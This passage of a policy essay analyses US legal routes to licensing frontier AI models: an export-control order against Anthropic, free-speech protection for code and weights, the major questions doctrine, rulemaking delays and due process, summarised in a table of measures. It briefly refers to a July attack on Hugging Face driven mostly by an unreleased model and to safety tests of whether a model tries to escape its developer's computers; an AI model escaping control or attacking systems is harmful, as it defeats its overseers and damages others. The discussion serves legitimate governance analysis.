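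### What the order could and could not stop

People who prefer existing law can point to how quickly the order worked. Without a licensing statute from Congress, officials got a frontier model off the market within hours and won concessions from its developer within three weeks. The power also influenced companies that never received a letter. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer limited its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

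The same facts weaken the claim that existing law makes licensing unnecessary. The White House used an export law to impose a license on one company ten days after its executive order disclaimed mandatory licensing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result a licensing regime nobody had asked for. McGinnis feared that an agency with vague powers would be unpredictable, but in this case the government acted unpredictably without a new agency. Anthropic, which lost the most from the order, still thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent statute.

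The order also had little to do with losing control of an AI system. It did not require Anthropic to stop training, and the company's American staff could have kept using both models internally. A ban on foreign customers would not have affected the unreleased model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face. An export order can disrupt research by excluding foreign employees, but Rozenshtein warns that some of them may be needed to fix the problem.

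### Free speech, code and weights

A new statute could fill these gaps, but the Constitution limits what it could contain. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American courts might treat licenses for AI models and secrecy rules for AI research. Mark and Scher find restrictions on research especially hard to defend, even though Scher also helped write MIRI's treaty proposal.

Computer code can be speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring a license to publish his encryption program, and the courts sided with him because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The decision is not binding today, and it did not protect code that only machines can read. By analogy, Mark and Scher expect protection for training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not for weights, which nobody can read as an argument. They think a model's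 answers are probably protected as the user's speech, but not as the model's own.

Publications have the strongest protection. Courts almost always reject prior restraints, which are government bans on speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a ban. According to Mark and Scher, the test from that case is whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

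In 1979, a court found the danger great enough to stop a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so higher courts never ruled on it. A law that made AI research secret would probably face the same test. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power. Officials could now cite the attack on Hugging Face, but the damage was limited and mostly repairable, so it would be weak support for banning a research paper.

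Licensing is easier to defend because it does not forbid the speech outright. If courts treat AI models as speech, a licensing law would need four safeguards:

- clear standards for approving or refusing a license
- prompt decisions
- a right to challenge a refusal in court
- a burden on the government to justify the refusal.

The June letter would do badly by these standards because it contained no criteria for getting a license and left Anthropic to apply for one.

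Courts would also ask whether a safety test targets what a model says or what it does. Rules about particular content must be narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose, a standard that few laws meet. Rules that apply regardless of content need only a substantial connection to an important purpose. A test of whether a model tries to escape its developer's computers looks like a rule about conduct, while a test of whether it will give instructions for a biological weapon looks more like a rule about content. Preventing such weapons, though, is about as compelling a purpose as a government can have. Mark and Scher warn that some judges may find loss of control too abstract to count as compelling, but the incidents of 2026 have weakened that objection since they wrote.

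### Authority from Congress

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used this doctrine in 2022 to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing the electricity industry away from coal under a general clause in an old law. In 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to AI licensing, and they found no agency with the necessary authority. If a court had reviewed the June order, the Commerce Department might have had to show that Congress clearly meant "export" to include answering a question online.

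The Defense Production Act lets presidents direct industry in the name of national defence. President Biden used it as a basis for his 2023 order on AI, and nobody challenged that order in court before President Trump revoked it. But the Act exists to secure supplies the country needs, so it is a poor basis for keeping a product off the market.

Even an agency with clear authority would be slow to issue rules. Before a major rule takes effect, the White House can review the draft for up to 90 days, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90. That is up to 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a training run just under the draft's compute threshold could by then produce a model that would have needed about three times as much compute when the draft was written. Mark and Scher want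 Congress to exempt AI licensing from most of these steps. This would keep the rules current, but it would also remove some of the public scrutiny that the June order lacked.

### Licenses that could survive in court

Mark and Scher are fairly optimistic about licensing if Congress writes the law carefully.

| Measure | Main legal difficulty | Mark and Scher's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| License to release a model or sell access to it | Needs a clear statute and the four safeguards | Likely to survive |
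| License to train a model | Needs the same, and the law must state when a developer gains a right to proceed | Likely to survive |
| Complete ban on development | Courts might treat it as a prior restraint | Risky if AI counts as speech |
| Secrecy rules for AI research | The government must show direct, immediate and irreparable damage | Likely to survive only with hard evidence |
| Licensing under the Defense Production Act | Congress never clearly granted the power | Too risky to rely on |

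Due process is easier to satisfy if governments require a license before a model is built. A company has little claim to a model that doesn't exist yet, but once it has a license, officials usually have to give it a hearing before revoking it. Mark and Scher therefore suggest licenses that expire unless renewed, and a law that spells out what a developer can expect at each stage. In an emergency, officials could still act before holding a hearing, since courts have long let them seize diseased food without first hearing from its owner. Officials should document their reasons whenever they treat one developer more harshly than others, because a company can sue over arbitrary treatment.

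The cost of compensation could be a further obstacle. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Mark and Scher leave open whether a developer that had already spent heavily on a model could demand compensation if officials refused to allow its release. If courts ruled that it could, refusing a license before training would cost the public far less than blocking the finished model.
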